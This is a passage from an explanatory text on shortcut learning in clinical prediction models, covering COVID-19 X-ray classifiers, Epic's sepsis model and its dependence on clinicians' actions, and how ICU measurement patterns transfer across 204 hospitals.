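The researchers therefore looked for the cause inside the images. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that they used explanation techniques and generative adversarial networks (networks that learn to produce realistic images). Such a network can redraw an X-ray to resemble the other class, and its changes show what distinguishes the classes in the training data. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where Lee's group works, reports that the shortcuts they found included text markers and the patient's position, both of which were specific to each dataset.

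Neither the attribution maps nor the failures on other data would have been enough alone. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, attribution maps often highlighted a marker that the model ignored. Here, the models also failed on data with different markers, as expected if they relied on the markers. And since a text marker is not a sign of disease, there is no medical explanation for the maps highlighting it. The patient's position is harder to judge, because a patient who is too ill to stand may be X-rayed lying down. Like the hour of a blood test, position can indicate how ill a patient is, but the relationship depends on local practice.

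This argument only required the attribution to suggest a cause for a failure that the external test had already found, so it did not have to measure an environmental share accurately.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up study, looked for shortcuts in the datasets instead of the models. It used networks that respond to a single property of the image, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. Researchers can run this kind of check before they train a model, but it can't show whether a given model uses the shortcut.

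### Sepsis models and doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals predict it with a model from Epic, which also makes their record software. According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version, but the AUC was 0.63 in an external test on 38,455 hospital stays.

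Researchers at the University of Michigan examined whether that version was picking up on doctors' own suspicions. They left the model unchanged and restricted which of its predictions counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives these results:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
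| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

With a stricter cut-off, at the first evidence of any treatment plan, Yang and colleagues report a figure of 0.47. The model was therefore no better than guessing before doctors acted, which is when a warning would help most.

Not all of this drop comes from process variables. Patients are often sicker later in their stay, so their heart rate and blood pressure also become more informative. Yang and colleagues point out that a cut-off changes both which patients are included and how much time is left before the outcome, so the drop doesn't isolate the contribution of clinical judgement. They add that neither feature importance nor a single removal experiment can establish that contribution.

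The pattern is much weaker in the second version of Epic's model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Yang and colleagues report that counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the range to 0.80 to 0.90. So a model can perform well on predictions made before doctors act, at least when these orders are used to measure when they acted.

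*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version as a locally trained set of boosted trees, with inputs that include medication, procedures and nursing records. Local training lets the model learn each hospital's practices, so good results in four health systems don't show that a fixed model from one of them would work in the others. Wong and colleagues still found large differences between institutions.

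High importance for process variables also doesn't mean that a model needs them. In *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU*, the ten inputs with the highest Shapley values included two treatments, mechanical ventilation and drugs that support blood pressure. Without the treatment variables, the AUC was still 0.858. However, the top ten also included lactate, which is recorded only if someone orders the test. Yang and colleagues warn that deleting orders and treatments is not enough, because suspicion also leads staff to take more measurements.

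Sometimes the target also depends on hospital processes. If researchers date the start of sepsis by the first antibiotic, a doctor's decision is part of the label. Process variables will then predict the label well partly because they helped to define it.

### Measurement habits across 204 hospitals

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, comes closest to testing the split across hospitals. The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Pike built models on three sets of inputs, each containing the one before:

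1. The latest measurements and other simple values (41 inputs).
2. The same, plus the severity, trend and variability of the measurements (325 inputs).
3. The same, plus how often and when staff took them (500 inputs).

Comparing the second set with the first gives the value of the patient's trajectory, and comparing the third with the second gives the value of the observation patterns. Pike first trained the models on 7,762 patients from one hospital. Adding trajectories lowered the log loss by 0.0136 for later patients at the same hospital and by 0.0145 for 43,878 patients at 204 hospitals in another database. Observation patterns were less consistent:

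| Training data | Test data | Change in log loss from adding observation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital | Same hospital, later years | −0.0056 |
| One hospital | 204 hospitals | +0.0011 |
| Many hospitals | Other hospitals in the same database | −0.0040 |
| Many hospitals | The single hospital, earlier patients | −0.0054 |
| Many hospitals | The single hospital, later patients | −0.0038 |

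Negative numbers are improvements. The confidence interval for the second row includes zero. When every hospital is weighted equally, however, observation patterns made predictions worse by 0.0034, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. This harm is small compared with the gain from trajectories.

The first two rows describe the same trained models, so any importance computed on the training data is the same for both, as in the billing-code example. The last three rows show that the same kind of variable can transfer when the training data cover many hospitals. In the two tests at the single hospital, it still transferred when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals may matter more than the number of patients. Pike acknowledges that the two databases also differ in other ways.

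Labeling all process variables environmental in advance would therefore be a mistake, but the earlier pattern persists. Pike cites one study from 2026 in which observation patterns made sepsis mortality models less transferable, and another in which they added little to trajectories for predicting kidney injury. Hospitals also still differ in what they record. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, a study of a model that warns of deterioration, found that one health system was missing far more data on trends in breathing rate than the others.

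Pike also tested a change in measurement habits by deleting measurements at random and recalculating all the inputs. When only a quarter of the measurements remained, models trained on complete records from many hospitals did worse with observation patterns than without them, by 0.0050. After retraining on records thinned in the same way, the models did better with the patterns, by 0.0041. The patterns still contained useful information, but their meaning had changed. In complete records, few measurements may mean that staff considered the patient stable, whereas in thinned records almost every patient has few.

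However, retraining raised the log loss of the model with observation patterns by 0.0175 on complete records. A less drastic option was to blend the predictions of the models with and without observation patterns, using 10,909 patients from the new database to set the weights. The weight on the model with observation patterns fell from 0.498 on complete records to 0.257 with half the measurements and 0.091 with a quarter.
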